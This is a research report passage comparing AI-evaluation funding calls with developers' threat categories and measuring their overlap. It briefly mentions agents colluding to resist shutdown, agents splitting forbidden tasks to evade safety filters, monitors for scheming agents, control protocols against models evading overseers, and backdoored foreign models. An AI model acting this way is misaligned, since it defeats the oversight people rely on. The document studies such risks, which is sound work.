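Every topic in the first two calls lies inside a common category. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, on biosecurity allows other topics, but only "within this domain", and the Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity has nearly the same clause. Applicants could therefore change the threat model but not the category. A psychologist studying how well a model deceives people over the phone could have applied under cybersecurity, where the Fund asked for tests developed with behavioural scientists, but one studying emotional dependence on chatbots had no obvious place to apply.

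For some of its topics, the biosecurity call also listed reading: OpenAI's work on an early warning system for biological threats, an Anthropic paper on overseeing language models, and research from the think tank RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. So company research was one of several influences, and the Fund wasn't simply repeating the companies' frameworks.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on agents is harder to match to the developers' threat categories. Its topics of oversight, tampering and unexpected behaviour all relate to loss of control. Systems for checking an agent's identity relate partly to cybersecurity, but banks and online shops would want them even if catastrophe were not a concern. Synthetic media falls outside the categories, though manipulation is the closest. The call sought tests of watermarks and other labels that identify AI-made images, audio,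 video and text, including whether an adversary can remove or forge them. It mentions fairness only as one of the properties on which evaluators would test the labelling techniques.

The Fund scored applicants on their record in AI safety and in the subject of the call. People without such a record could apply if their project was well scoped, and the Fund suggested that they recruit experienced advisers. Another criterion, equity, concerned diversity among researchers rather than the effects of models on disadvantaged people.

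All three calls promise that the Fund is independent of its funders and that criticism of them will not rule out a proposal. This protects an evaluator who publishes a harsh result, but it doesn't help one whose subject is missing from the calls, since the Fund had already chosen the subjects.

The promise also dates from before the Forum, the companies' own association, took over from the Meridian Institute in 2025. The Forum reported that the eleven grants of December 2025 came to more than $5 million, so at most about half of the total can be left, and probably a good deal less after the first round. The Forum intends to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. It has not named the bottlenecks, and they could lie outside the frameworks' categories. But an association of developers will now decide what is urgent, and a narrow brief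 leaves applicants less room than the 2024 calls did to argue for something else.

### The 2026 call on interacting agents

In June 2026 Google DeepMind backed a funding call to study what happens when many AI agents, built and deployed by different organisations, interact. This subject is not among the categories in Google's own framework. The call's other backers are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call offered up to $10 million, about as much as the whole AI Safety Fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives as the reason that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation.

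If every hotel in a city let an AI agent set its prices, the agents might learn to keep prices high together without any owner telling them to. An evaluator who tested each agent alone could find nothing wrong, because the harm comes only from how the agents respond to one another.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four areas of work: building realistic simulated environments, studying how groups of agents behave, testing the systems through which agents identify themselves and make commitments, and developing ways to monitor and control whole populations of agents. The backers emphasize the first because nobody can compare results in the other three without good test environments. The questions in each area are guidance, and the backers welcome proposals on other topics that advance the same goals.

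Some of the listed dangers belong to the common categories. Agents that cooperate to resist being shut down are a case of loss of control. Agents might also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces so that no single agent's safety filter catches it, which matters for preventing biological or cyber misuse. But no framework threshold described so far would require a developer to act on collusion between companies' agents or on failures that spread from one agent to the next. An evaluator could use this funding to work entirely outside the common categories, or stay within them by studying resistance to shutdown.

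The funding leads evaluators to study subjects outside the frameworks, but those subjects may still match the company's interests. The backers credit three papers with inspiring the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which are funding it. A developer can therefore influence what outside evaluators study through its research as well as its safety framework, and comparing a call only with the framework would miss that.

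One selection criterion for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether some market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, which works against simple duplication. The AI Safety Fund's published criteria had no such test. Applicants to the Foundation's call could ask for up to $1 million over one or two years, while the Fund's open calls allowed a maximum of one year. For-profit companies could join the Foundation's projects only as partners, so commercial evaluators could not lead them. Applications closed on 8 August, and the backers planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026.

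### OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's recent calls for research are the best evidence against a close match between funded evaluations and developers' threat categories. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, a subject well outside the common categories. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) lists datasets, "evals" and scoring rubrics among the results it wanted, so some of this money was for evaluation. One suggested project was to study mental health slang that OpenAI's classifiers may miss.

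OpenAI received more than 1,000 entries, while the AI Safety Fund's open calls drew over 100. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the Fund wanted technical teams able to run projects of several hundred thousand dollars, while OpenAI also welcomed people with personal experience of mental illness. Even so, a shortage of willing researchers can't be the main reason so few evaluation calls cover this subject.

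A larger programme followed in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* committed $5 million to studies of people aged 13 to 17. The priorities are emotional development, social relationships, differences between groups of teenagers, and protective measures such as age-appropriate design. None of these falls within the common categories. In November OpenAI pledged another $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, whose teams keep control of their conclusions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The three commitments total up to $9 million, close to the AI Safety Fund's total from all its donors.

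Most of this work will measure what happens to people rather than what a model can do. It is closer to the years-long study that the radiologists would need than to a benchmark a company can run before release. The funding conditions also tie the research on teenagers to OpenAI's needs. Reviewers consider whether a proposal complements the company's internal research and may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. Grantees must send OpenAI a final report but need not publish. However, OpenAI also scores projects on whether they can produce trustworthy findings that might be unfavourable to AI providers. OpenAI thus has some influence over the research it funds, but the subject did not come from its Preparedness Framework.

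OpenAI's grants for policy ideas also fall mostly outside the threat categories. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names 14 projects that share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Nine concern economic opportunity. Of the other five, one develops warning signs for AI that improves itself uncontrollably, one deals with sharing information on biological risks, and one trains national security professionals in AI safety. Few of the 14 are evaluations of AI. The clearest example is a Brazilian hospital's controlled test of a system that organises patients' records, which no safety framework would call for.

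OpenAI's more general research support only partly follows the leading developers' threat categories. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) lists robustness, privacy, agent oversight and misuse prevention among the fellowship's subjects, and privacy is plainly outside those categories. OpenAI keeps closer to the usual concerns when it brings evaluators into the company. Its first embedded assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

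The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit separate from the company's own grant programmes, works on a much larger scale. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: biological threats, cyber threats, model safety and AI's effects on young people. The first three closely match the common categories. The Foundation considers AI's economic effects part of the same agenda but handles them in a separate programme.

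Counting all of that as evaluation money would exaggerate the match, however. Zaremba's biological plans are about protection, such as detecting outbreaks early, cleaning indoor air and improving protective equipment, and much of the cyber money is to help poorly funded institutions secure their systems. His call for independent institutions to evaluate AI comes under model safety. SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test, has a grant from the Foundation, but the terms restrict the money to its work on detecting pathogens, so its AI evaluators get none of it. The terms put no limits on what any of its teams may publish. Zaremba gives no breakdown of the $130 million, so evaluators, in any category, could receive a large part of it or very little.

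## What governments and foundations ask evaluators to study

Companies can be expected to pay for tests of their own threat categories, so the second premise needs evidence from funders that don't sell AI models. Governments and charitable foundations come closest to being independent, although neither group is wholly separate from the industry.

### The UK AI Security Institute

In autumn 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had two programmes open on very different subjects. One was a bounty for evaluations. *Evals bounty* lists societal impacts, offensive cyber, dual-use chemistry and biology, and autonomous systems among the domains in which the institute evaluated models, but the bounty covered only autonomous systems. The institute wanted tests of whether a model can carry out risky tasks without human help, such as copying itself across the internet.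 It also offered to buy or license scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors, because testing a poorly equipped model would underestimate its abilities.

Entrants submitted a design by 14 December 2024. Those selected received £2,000 for computing costs and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the test. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, which is at most a few weeks' work. These sums suit people who can already build agent tests better than they suit a laboratory that would first have to learn how.

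The institute introduced its threat models by referring entrants to papers from Google DeepMind, METR and Anthropic and a guide by Apollo Research, so newcomers who followed the reading list would have learned the subject from established organizations. It also thanked METR for its help. But the institute wasn't copying the developers' latest frameworks, because Anthropic had demoted self-replication only weeks earlier.

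The other programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, was about how the spread of AI affects society. The UK government launched it in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists AI-generated misinformation, the protection of critical infrastructure, changes in the labour market and infrastructure for AI agents among the suggested topics.

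More than 300 applicants responded, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Outside reviewers cut the field to 82, a panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the awards totalled at most £4 million, less than half of what the government had offered. The winners include a study of how disinformation could cause disorder after a security incident, a project on overseeing language models in clinics, and one on the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. None of the 20 titles refers to weapons or AI-assisted hacking. One of the programme's themes is the effect of automation on operators' skills, the same kind of harm as the radiologists' loss of skill.

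Few of these projects test models. The clearest cases are an Oxford team's evaluations of agents that control a computer's operating system, a King's College London project on how groups of AI agents cooperate, and an assessment of how well models can tell where a photograph was taken. The institute described model evaluation as one component of this field. A researcher interested in workers or privacy could get a grant to study those subjects, but the money set aside for building tests was for autonomy.

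The institute's remit changed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, gave it its present name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would concentrate on as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

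Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to parliament, Kyle (2025) added that the institute's work did not centre on bias and that his department handled the subject elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told reporters that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

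Kyle was partly right about the past. Bias does not appear among the suggested topics for the systemic grants or in the titles of the 20 winners, so the change took little away from existing grantees. But societal impacts had been one of the institute's domains, and after the announcement anyone planning a bias evaluation had little reason to apply. The institute still doesn't fully match the developers, because it covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which lie outside the three common categories. The partnership with Anthropic announced in the same press release was about using AI in public services and economic growth, though the timing may look suspicious.

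The institute opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March, less than three weeks after the change of name. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* gives the four priority areas:

1. Safeguards against misuse.
2. Control protocols, which are ways of limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to evade its overseers.
3. Alignment, meaning that a model's aims and actions match what people intend.
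4. Resilience in the systems and infrastructure that rely on AI.

Control and alignment both fall under loss of control, and misuse covers the weapons and cyber categories. Resilience is broader because it includes failures that could happen without an attacker or a model acting against instructions. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives the example of failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The fund could pay for 25 projects even if each received the maximum grant.

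The institute welcomed other topics within its remit, which no longer focused on bias. Each shortlisted applicant typically spent two weeks revising the full application with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The institute's specialists could therefore influence a project's threat model as well as its category.

The institute also buys evaluations directly. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the government's procurement site, Find Tender, records a contract for outside help with two of the common categories. The institute awarded the contract through an existing purchasing scheme without first publishing a call for competition, so groups that wanted to study another subject had no call to respond to.

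The largest of these programmes, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. That is more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. All the funded work concerns how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and most of it is probably research rather than tests. The backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the programme is weak evidence of what governments choose when companies aren't involved.

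### The European Commission's AI Office

The AI Office's tender is the best evidence that a public funder's list can go beyond the developers'. Its purpose is to help the office judge the risks of general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots:

1. CBRN risks.
2. Cyber offence.
3. Loss of control.
4. Harmful manipulation.
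5. Sociotechnical risks.
6. Software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents, for use across all the risks.

The first four lots match the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, singles out for the most capable models. The Commission also funded evaluation of sociotechnical risks, which are not among those four. Harmful manipulation, which is rare in the developers' frameworks, has a separate lot.

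The short description in the notice doesn't define "sociotechnical", but two clues suggest its meaning. When the AI Office invited evaluators to a workshop in December 2024, its list of risks also included major accidents, discrimination and privacy, according to BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*. Discrimination and privacy would fit naturally under the new heading. The consortium that won the lot includes Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

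The five risk lots involve the same types of task, though the scope varies. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. It fits existing public evaluations into this framework and builds new ones that only the Commission may use. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk, runs red-teaming or uplift studies on request, and briefs the office on new developments.

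For biased CV screening, the consortium and the AI Office might set a threshold, such as the largest acceptable gap between ethnic groups. The consortium would look for existing bias tests that measure this gap and would also write pairs of CVs that no developer has seen. The threshold is the important step because the developers' own frameworks had none for discrimination, and this lot could produce one.

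Keeping the new tests private makes the results more trustworthy, because developers can't train their models on the answers. But it also means other evaluators can't reuse them, and outsiders can't check whether the tests cover the right harms.

By July 2025 the Commission estimated the whole tender at €9,330,000, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), slightly more than the figure announced earlier. An early breakdown gave €1.8 million to CBRN, €2 million to cyber offence, €1.8 million to loss of control and about €3.5 million to the other three lots together. The common categories therefore had about 60% of the money in that breakdown.

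The CBRN and sociotechnical lots went to very different groups. FAR.AI's CBRN consortium includes SecureBio and, as a subcontractor, Nemesys Insights, the two groups that built the AI Safety Fund's early biology benchmarks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot.

A consultancy, Technopolis Group, leads the sociotechnical work, which began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The consultancy's partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Technopolis had already worked with the AI Office, supporting the preparation of the Code of Practice, but most of its partners come from policy research and consulting, not from AI safety. The separate lot for sociotechnical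 harms thus brought in different kinds of evaluators.

### The US centre at NIST

Of the three governments' bodies, the American one has the narrowest list and offers outsiders the least. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it, now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

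The centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A Commerce Department announcement, reproduced by the American science-policy organisation SSTI, used the same wording when the centre had its old name. The examples don't include loss of control, although most of the developers covered either that or automated AI research. The focus on "demonstrable" risks may explain the omission, since critics of work on loss of control often object that the danger is hypothetical.

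The centre also evaluates foreign systems for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This part of the list reflects a state's interests, and developers' frameworks have no category for a rival country's model designed to act against its users.

NIST's page on the centre describes voluntary agreements it plans with developers and evaluators and its work with other agencies, but no grants for outside evaluators. Some money does reach outsiders. SecureBio says the centre awarded it a major government contract for biological threat evaluations. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article from a company that helps people find grants, puts federal funding for NIST's AI measurement work at $55 million, but that appears to be the agency's budget, not money evaluators could apply for. IFP, a Washington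 think tank, wants Congress to give the centre proper resources for its assigned tasks. For now, the centre influences new entrants mainly through the subjects it tests itself.

### Foundations that begin with catastrophe

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has offered the largest individual grants for evaluations described so far. After its 2023 call for agent benchmarks, it invited academics, non-profits, companies and independent researchers to apply for grants of $200,000 to $5 million in its call on capability evaluations. A $5 million grant would have been roughly as large as all eleven grants that the AI Safety Fund announced in December 2025 combined.

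Open Philanthropy's call had three parts: harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophic risks, a better science of evaluation, and better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators. Only the benchmarks had to concern particular dangers. Better methods and access could help someone testing for bias as much as someone testing for weapons knowledge, although the foundation funded them because of catastrophic risk. It placed its AI programme under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", beside biosecurity, so the emphasis on catastrophe came from how the foundation divides up all its work.

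Applicants seem to have been readiest to propose benchmarks. A week before the deadline, a grantmaker at the foundation wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that it had received many strong proposals for catastrophic-risk benchmarks, but that there was still plenty of easy, valuable work to do on third-party access and the science of evaluation. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the shortage was in work that could have helped evaluators in any category, not in work on the developers' categories.

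Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has put safety money into at least three pooled programmes: the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the 2026 call on interacting agents. AI companies or their charitable arms contributed to all three. The subjects range from biological weapons to collusion between agents, so the foundation's choices don't simply follow the developers' frameworks. But they are poor evidence of what it would fund without company involvement.

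The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, usually in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. It funds work on automated research and forecasting, security, interactions between AI agents, and neurotechnology, which appears in none of the developers' frameworks. The institute's *Request for Proposals* on security asks for AI tools that find software flaws, systems with mathematically provable security, and computing infrastructure that no single organisation controls. The institute treats concentration of control as a danger in itself, unlike the developers' common categories.

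Most of that list is for building defences rather than tests. The institute also gives four past projects as examples. Only one is a model evaluation, and it measures offensive cyber ability using realistic hacking exercises in which the target system changes as the model acts on it. Although the institute's general interests are unusual, this evaluation falls in one of the developers' most common threat categories.

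### Funders that begin with rights

Some European funders start with the people AI systems already affect. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools charitable money for civil-society groups, offered €2 million in one round. The fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* describes the concerns of one recipient, the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, which include discrimination by algorithms, the rights of clickworkers (people paid small sums for online tasks such as labelling data), surveillance of migrants, and control of AI by a few large companies. Frontier safety frameworks cover hardly any of these concerns.

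AlgorithmWatch planned to press for enforcement of the AI Act and to investigate online platforms, partly by using its legal rights to request their data. Such investigations can reveal harms that no benchmark would detect, because they examine how a platform affected real people, but they wouldn't give a developer a score for an unreleased model.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) takes a similar approach with public money. Its *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) was a tender for mapping high-risk systems and interviewing specialists about them. Its *Negotiated procedure for a low value contract* (2025) was for legal and technical expertise on AI and fundamental rights, and neither contract was for testing a model.

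The clearest calls for research on mental health and children came from a company, OpenAI. Its grants on mental health and teenagers, described earlier, accept evaluations among other kinds of research.

### The funders compared

The table sorts these programmes by what their funders asked for and includes the company-backed calls for comparison. "Central" means the funder gave the category its own call, lot, priority or theme. "Mentioned" means the category appears only as an example or as part of something broader, such as misuse. For Coefficient Giving, "mentioned" also covers categories that applicants could apply under if they supplied a catastrophic threat model. The last column shows whether the money is mainly for testing models or for the means to test them.

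| Funder and programme | CBRN | Cyberattack | Automated AI research or loss of control | Manipulation or misinformation | Other harms | Mainly for tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, bounty | absent | absent | central | absent | absent | yes |
| AI Security Institute, systemic grants | absent | mentioned | mentioned | central | central (work, privacy) | partly |
| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | mentioned | central | central | absent | mentioned (failing infrastructure) | partly |
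| Alignment Project | absent | absent | central | absent | absent | no |
| European Commission, tender | central | central | central | central | central (sociotechnical) | yes |
| US centre at NIST, own remit | central | central | absent | mentioned | absent | yes |
| FRA, contracts | absent | absent | absent | absent | central (rights) | no |
| Coefficient Giving, capability evaluations | mentioned | central | central | mentioned | absent | yes |
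| Foresight Institute, security call | absent | central | mentioned | absent | mentioned (concentration of control) | partly |
| European AI & Society Fund | absent | absent | absent | absent | central (discrimination, work) | no |
| Anthropic, 2024 call | central | central | central | central | mentioned (bias, dependence) | yes |
| AI Safety Fund | central | central | central | mentioned | absent | partly |
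| Call on interacting agents | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | absent | central (collusion) | partly |
| OpenAI, mental health and teenagers | absent | absent | absent | absent | central (well-being) | partly |

Harms outside the developers' usual categories are central to six of the fourteen programmes, while cyberattack and loss of control are central to seven each. The match with the developers' categories appears among the five programmes that mainly pay for tests. All five make at least one of those categories central. Only the European Commission does the same for other harms, and three of the five leave them out entirely. Funders will pay for interviews with workers about AI or studies of how clinicians should supervise it, but they seldom pay for tests of whether a model harms those workers or patients.

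The second premise therefore holds fairly well for evaluations in the narrow sense and poorly for research on AI's harms in general. The table gives a bounty worth at most tens of thousands of pounds per entrant the same weight as a programme worth £27 million. Weighting the rows by money would put loss of control well ahead in Britain, though much of that money pays for research on making models safer.

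Biological weapons are a surprising exception. They appear in nearly every developer's framework but are central to only four of the fourteen programmes. Part of the reason may be that a public call for detailed tests of weapons knowledge could itself spread dangerous information. A government may therefore prefer to contract with a known group, as the American centre did with SecureBio.

Funders' lists of risks don't divide neatly by type of funder, either. Anthropic's 2024 call gave more room to bias and dependence than Coefficient Giving's did. The American government's list omits loss of control, which most of the leading developers worry about. The British institute moved away from bias within months of awarding grants on work and privacy, while the Commission's tender gave sociotechnical risks the same standing as weapons and cyberattack.

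## How to measure the overlap

Two readers can disagree about whether the same two lists match. Counting matches still requires judgement, but it makes clear where the judgement is made. There are several ways to count a match, and they can give very different results for the same funder.

### Containment, the Jaccard index and shares

Let F be the set of categories a funder names and D the set the developers name. F ∩ D contains the categories on both lists, F ∪ D contains the categories on at least one, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of categories in it.

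- Containment is |F ∩ D| / |D|, the fraction of the developers' categories that the funder also names.
- The Jaccard index is |F ∩ D| / |F ∪ D|, the number of shared categories divided by the number on either list. It equals 1 only when the lists are identical.
- The grant share is the fraction of a funder's grants that fall in D, and the money share is the fraction of its spending that does.

A funder can reach a containment of 1 by naming every category. The Jaccard index penalizes extra categories, but it can give the same score to a funder much narrower than the developers and one much broader. If D has three categories, including cyberattack, a funder that names only cyberattack has a Jaccard index of 1/3, and so does a funder that names all three and six others. Their containment scores are 1/3 and 1, so it makes sense to report both measures.

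Neither figure reflects weight, because a passing mention on a list counts as much as a main priority. Shares reflect weight better, but the share of grants and the share of money can differ widely. If a foundation makes nine grants of £50,000 for work on bias and one of £5 million for work on biological weapons, 10% of its grants and 92% of its money go to biological weapons. Shares also don't measure breadth, since a fund that paid only for cyber tests would have a grant share of 100% while covering a single category.

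All of these figures rise when the categories are broad. Two lists that agree completely on "cyber" may not share a single threat model.

### Anthropic's six topics

Anthropic's 2024 call is a convenient test because it has a clear list. Let F be the six topics Anthropic placed under its safety levels: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, model autonomy, other national security risks, social manipulation and misalignment. Let D be the three threats that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies as the most common in developers' frameworks: biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. CBRN includes biological weapons, and Anthropic listed AI research under autonomy, so F covers all three threats in D, plus three other topics. Containment is therefore 3/3, or 1, and the Jaccard index is 3/6, or 0.5.

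The containment figure is robust, but the Jaccard index depends heavily on how the coder counts topics:

| How the coder treats Anthropic's call | Containment | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Six topics as written | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Leave out "other national security risks", which names no particular danger | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Leave it out, and merge autonomy and misalignment into one category with automated AI research | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
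| Keep all six topics, but split autonomy into its three parts | 1 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Keep all six topics, and add the eight societal harms from the call's second part | 1 | 3/14 = 0.21 |

Every row describes the same document. The last row is the most misleading, because Anthropic put all eight societal harms in one bullet point and the index gives each of them the same weight as cyberattack.

The overlap also depends on which developer's list is used. Google DeepMind's framework had five categories in December 2025, all of them among the six topics in Anthropic's call, which gives a Jaccard index of 5/6. Anthropic's own framework had three categories at that date, for an index of 3/6, and Meta's had two, for 2/6. Anthropic's call therefore overlaps more with Google DeepMind's framework than with Anthropic's own, because Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation and misalignment.

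### The AI Safety Fund's eleven grants

Lists show only what a funder wanted, so the table covers projects that one fund actually funded, the eleven grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025. The announcement gives little more than their titles. The table counts the grants in two ways. The strict count includes a grant only if its title points to biology or cybersecurity. The loose count adds projects that probably belong in those categories and the one about deception, which falls under loss of control.

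| Recipient | Subject, from the title | Likely category | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | detecting biological threats that mimic proteins | biology | yes | yes |
| Faculty AI | automated red-teaming for biosecurity | biology | yes | yes |
| Morgan State University | people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI | cyber | yes | yes |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers | cyber | yes | yes |
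| Nemesys Insights | "ICS" benchmark and uplift study | cyber, if ICS means industrial control systems | yes | yes |
| SecureBio | agents' ability to carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | probably biology | no | yes |
| FutureHouse | benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | perhaps biology | no | yes |
| Apollo Research | monitors for scheming agents | deception | no | yes |
| FAR.AI | the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | unclear, perhaps safeguards | no | no |
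| Institute for Decentralized AI | oversight of networks of agents | multi-agent | no | no |
| University of Toronto | how agents sanction one another | multi-agent | no | no |
| Total | | | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

The strict share is 45% and the loose share 73%, but other defensible choices would widen that range. If ICS turned out to mean something else, the strict count would drop to four. A generous coder could raise the loose count to ten by treating FAR.AI's project as misuse and the oversight of agent networks as loss of control.

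None of the grant titles concerns automated AI research, so the grants cover only two of the three most common framework threats, a containment of 2/3. Anthropic's call covers all three, a containment of 1. If the third category is broadened to "automated AI research or loss of control", Apollo's project falls within it and the grants' containment also rises to 1.

The share of the money is harder to measure, because the Forum reported only a total of more than $5 million. In its calls, the AI Safety Fund planned to pay $350,000 to $600,000 for each biology or cyber project, so the five strict grants probably cost $1.75 million to $3 million together. That is roughly 35% to 60% of the total, assuming every grant stayed within the limits of its call.

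Even the cases that look clear in the table are uncertain, because a project's title may not show which threat it studies. The Illinois team might be testing whether an agent can break into computers, which is the threat the frameworks cover, or whether a malicious web page can hijack the agent. The Morgan State study compares people with and without AI tools, but those people could be defenders. The AI Safety Fund sought uplift studies in its cybersecurity call partly because AI might increase the number of competent defenders as well as attackers. The California project sounds like a detector for dangerous proteins, which would be useful against biological weapons but would not evaluate an AI model. Counting finished evaluations instead of grants would settle some of these cases.

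Much of the overlap was built into the calls. Two of the three accepted only biology or cybersecurity, and the Fund aimed to make eight to ten grants across those two subjects. At most eight of the eleven titles look as if they could have come from those two calls. A high grant share here mostly reflects how the Fund divided its calls, and is weak evidence of what researchers would have proposed if they had been free to choose.

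The third call was the most open. The Forum's announcement describes its subject as agent evaluation and "Synthetic Content", and the AI Safety Fund had asked for tests of watermarks and other labels on AI-made media. None of the eleven titles mentions synthetic media or identity systems for agents, another topic in the call. The two multi-agent projects and Apollo's monitors fit its topics of oversight and unexpected behaviour. The Fund may have received no good proposals on synthetic media, or may have preferred others, and the announcement doesn't say which. Coding the call instead of the titles would have credited the Fund with a subject that the titles don't show it funding.

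### Choosing a baseline

The share of a fund's grants that goes to biology and cyber needs a baseline, an estimate of the share they would get if the funder had no preference for them. A 45% share would be remarkable if these were two dangers among a hundred, but not if they were two among four. Dividing the observed share by the expected share gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means no concentration.

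*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest available baseline. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and sorts them into 24 subdomains, from discrimination and privacy to environmental harm. One subdomain covers both cyberattacks and weapons. Automated AI research has no subdomain of its own, and the nearest is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", whose description mentions AI development. The three most common threats in developers' frameworks therefore fall into two of the 24 subdomains.

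Published lists of risks don't usually concentrate on the two subdomains that contain the developers' common threats. The median list covers eight subdomains, and none covers all 24. Of the 72 documents that Slattery and colleagues could code, 13 include both of the developers' subdomains. One of the 13, the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues that helped define dangerous-capability evaluation, covers only those two. So a funder that names both is doing what fewer than a fifth of these documents do. If it named only those two, its list would have the same scope as the Shevlane paper, on which much of this kind of testing is based.

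The other baseline is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has eight risks:

1. AI-generated content and criminal activity
2. Influence and manipulation
3. Cyberattacks
4. Biological and chemical risks
5. Reliability challenges
6. Loss of control
7. Labour market impacts
8. Risks to human autonomy

Anthropic's call shows how much the choice of list matters. Its six main topics fall into four of the repository's 24 subdomains, or 17%, with the national security topic left out. Adding the societal harms brings the total to about eight, or a third, the same as the median list. The six topics cover four of the international report's eight risks, and the whole call covers about six, or three-quarters.

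For the AI Safety Fund's grants, the simplest assumption is that every item on the baseline list is equally likely to get a grant. For the loose count, the table adds loss of control from the international report and two items from the repository, dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals.

| Baseline | Expected share, strict | Observed 45% is | Expected share, loose | Observed 73% is |
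|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository, 24 subdomains | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 times as high | 3 of 24 (13%) | 6 times as high |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 risks | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1.8 times as high | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1.9 times as high |

With the repository as the baseline, the Fund looks intensely focused on the developers' categories. With the international report, it looks moderately focused.

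Part of the difference comes from how the two sources group threats. The repository combines weapons and cyberattacks, while the international report separates them. Splitting the repository's subdomain in two would make the expected share 2 of 25 and lower the strict ratio from 11 to just under 6. One could also object that many of the repository's subdomains, such as governance failure, can't be found by testing a model. But removing all six subdomains on socioeconomic and environmental harm only lowers the ratio from 11 to 8.

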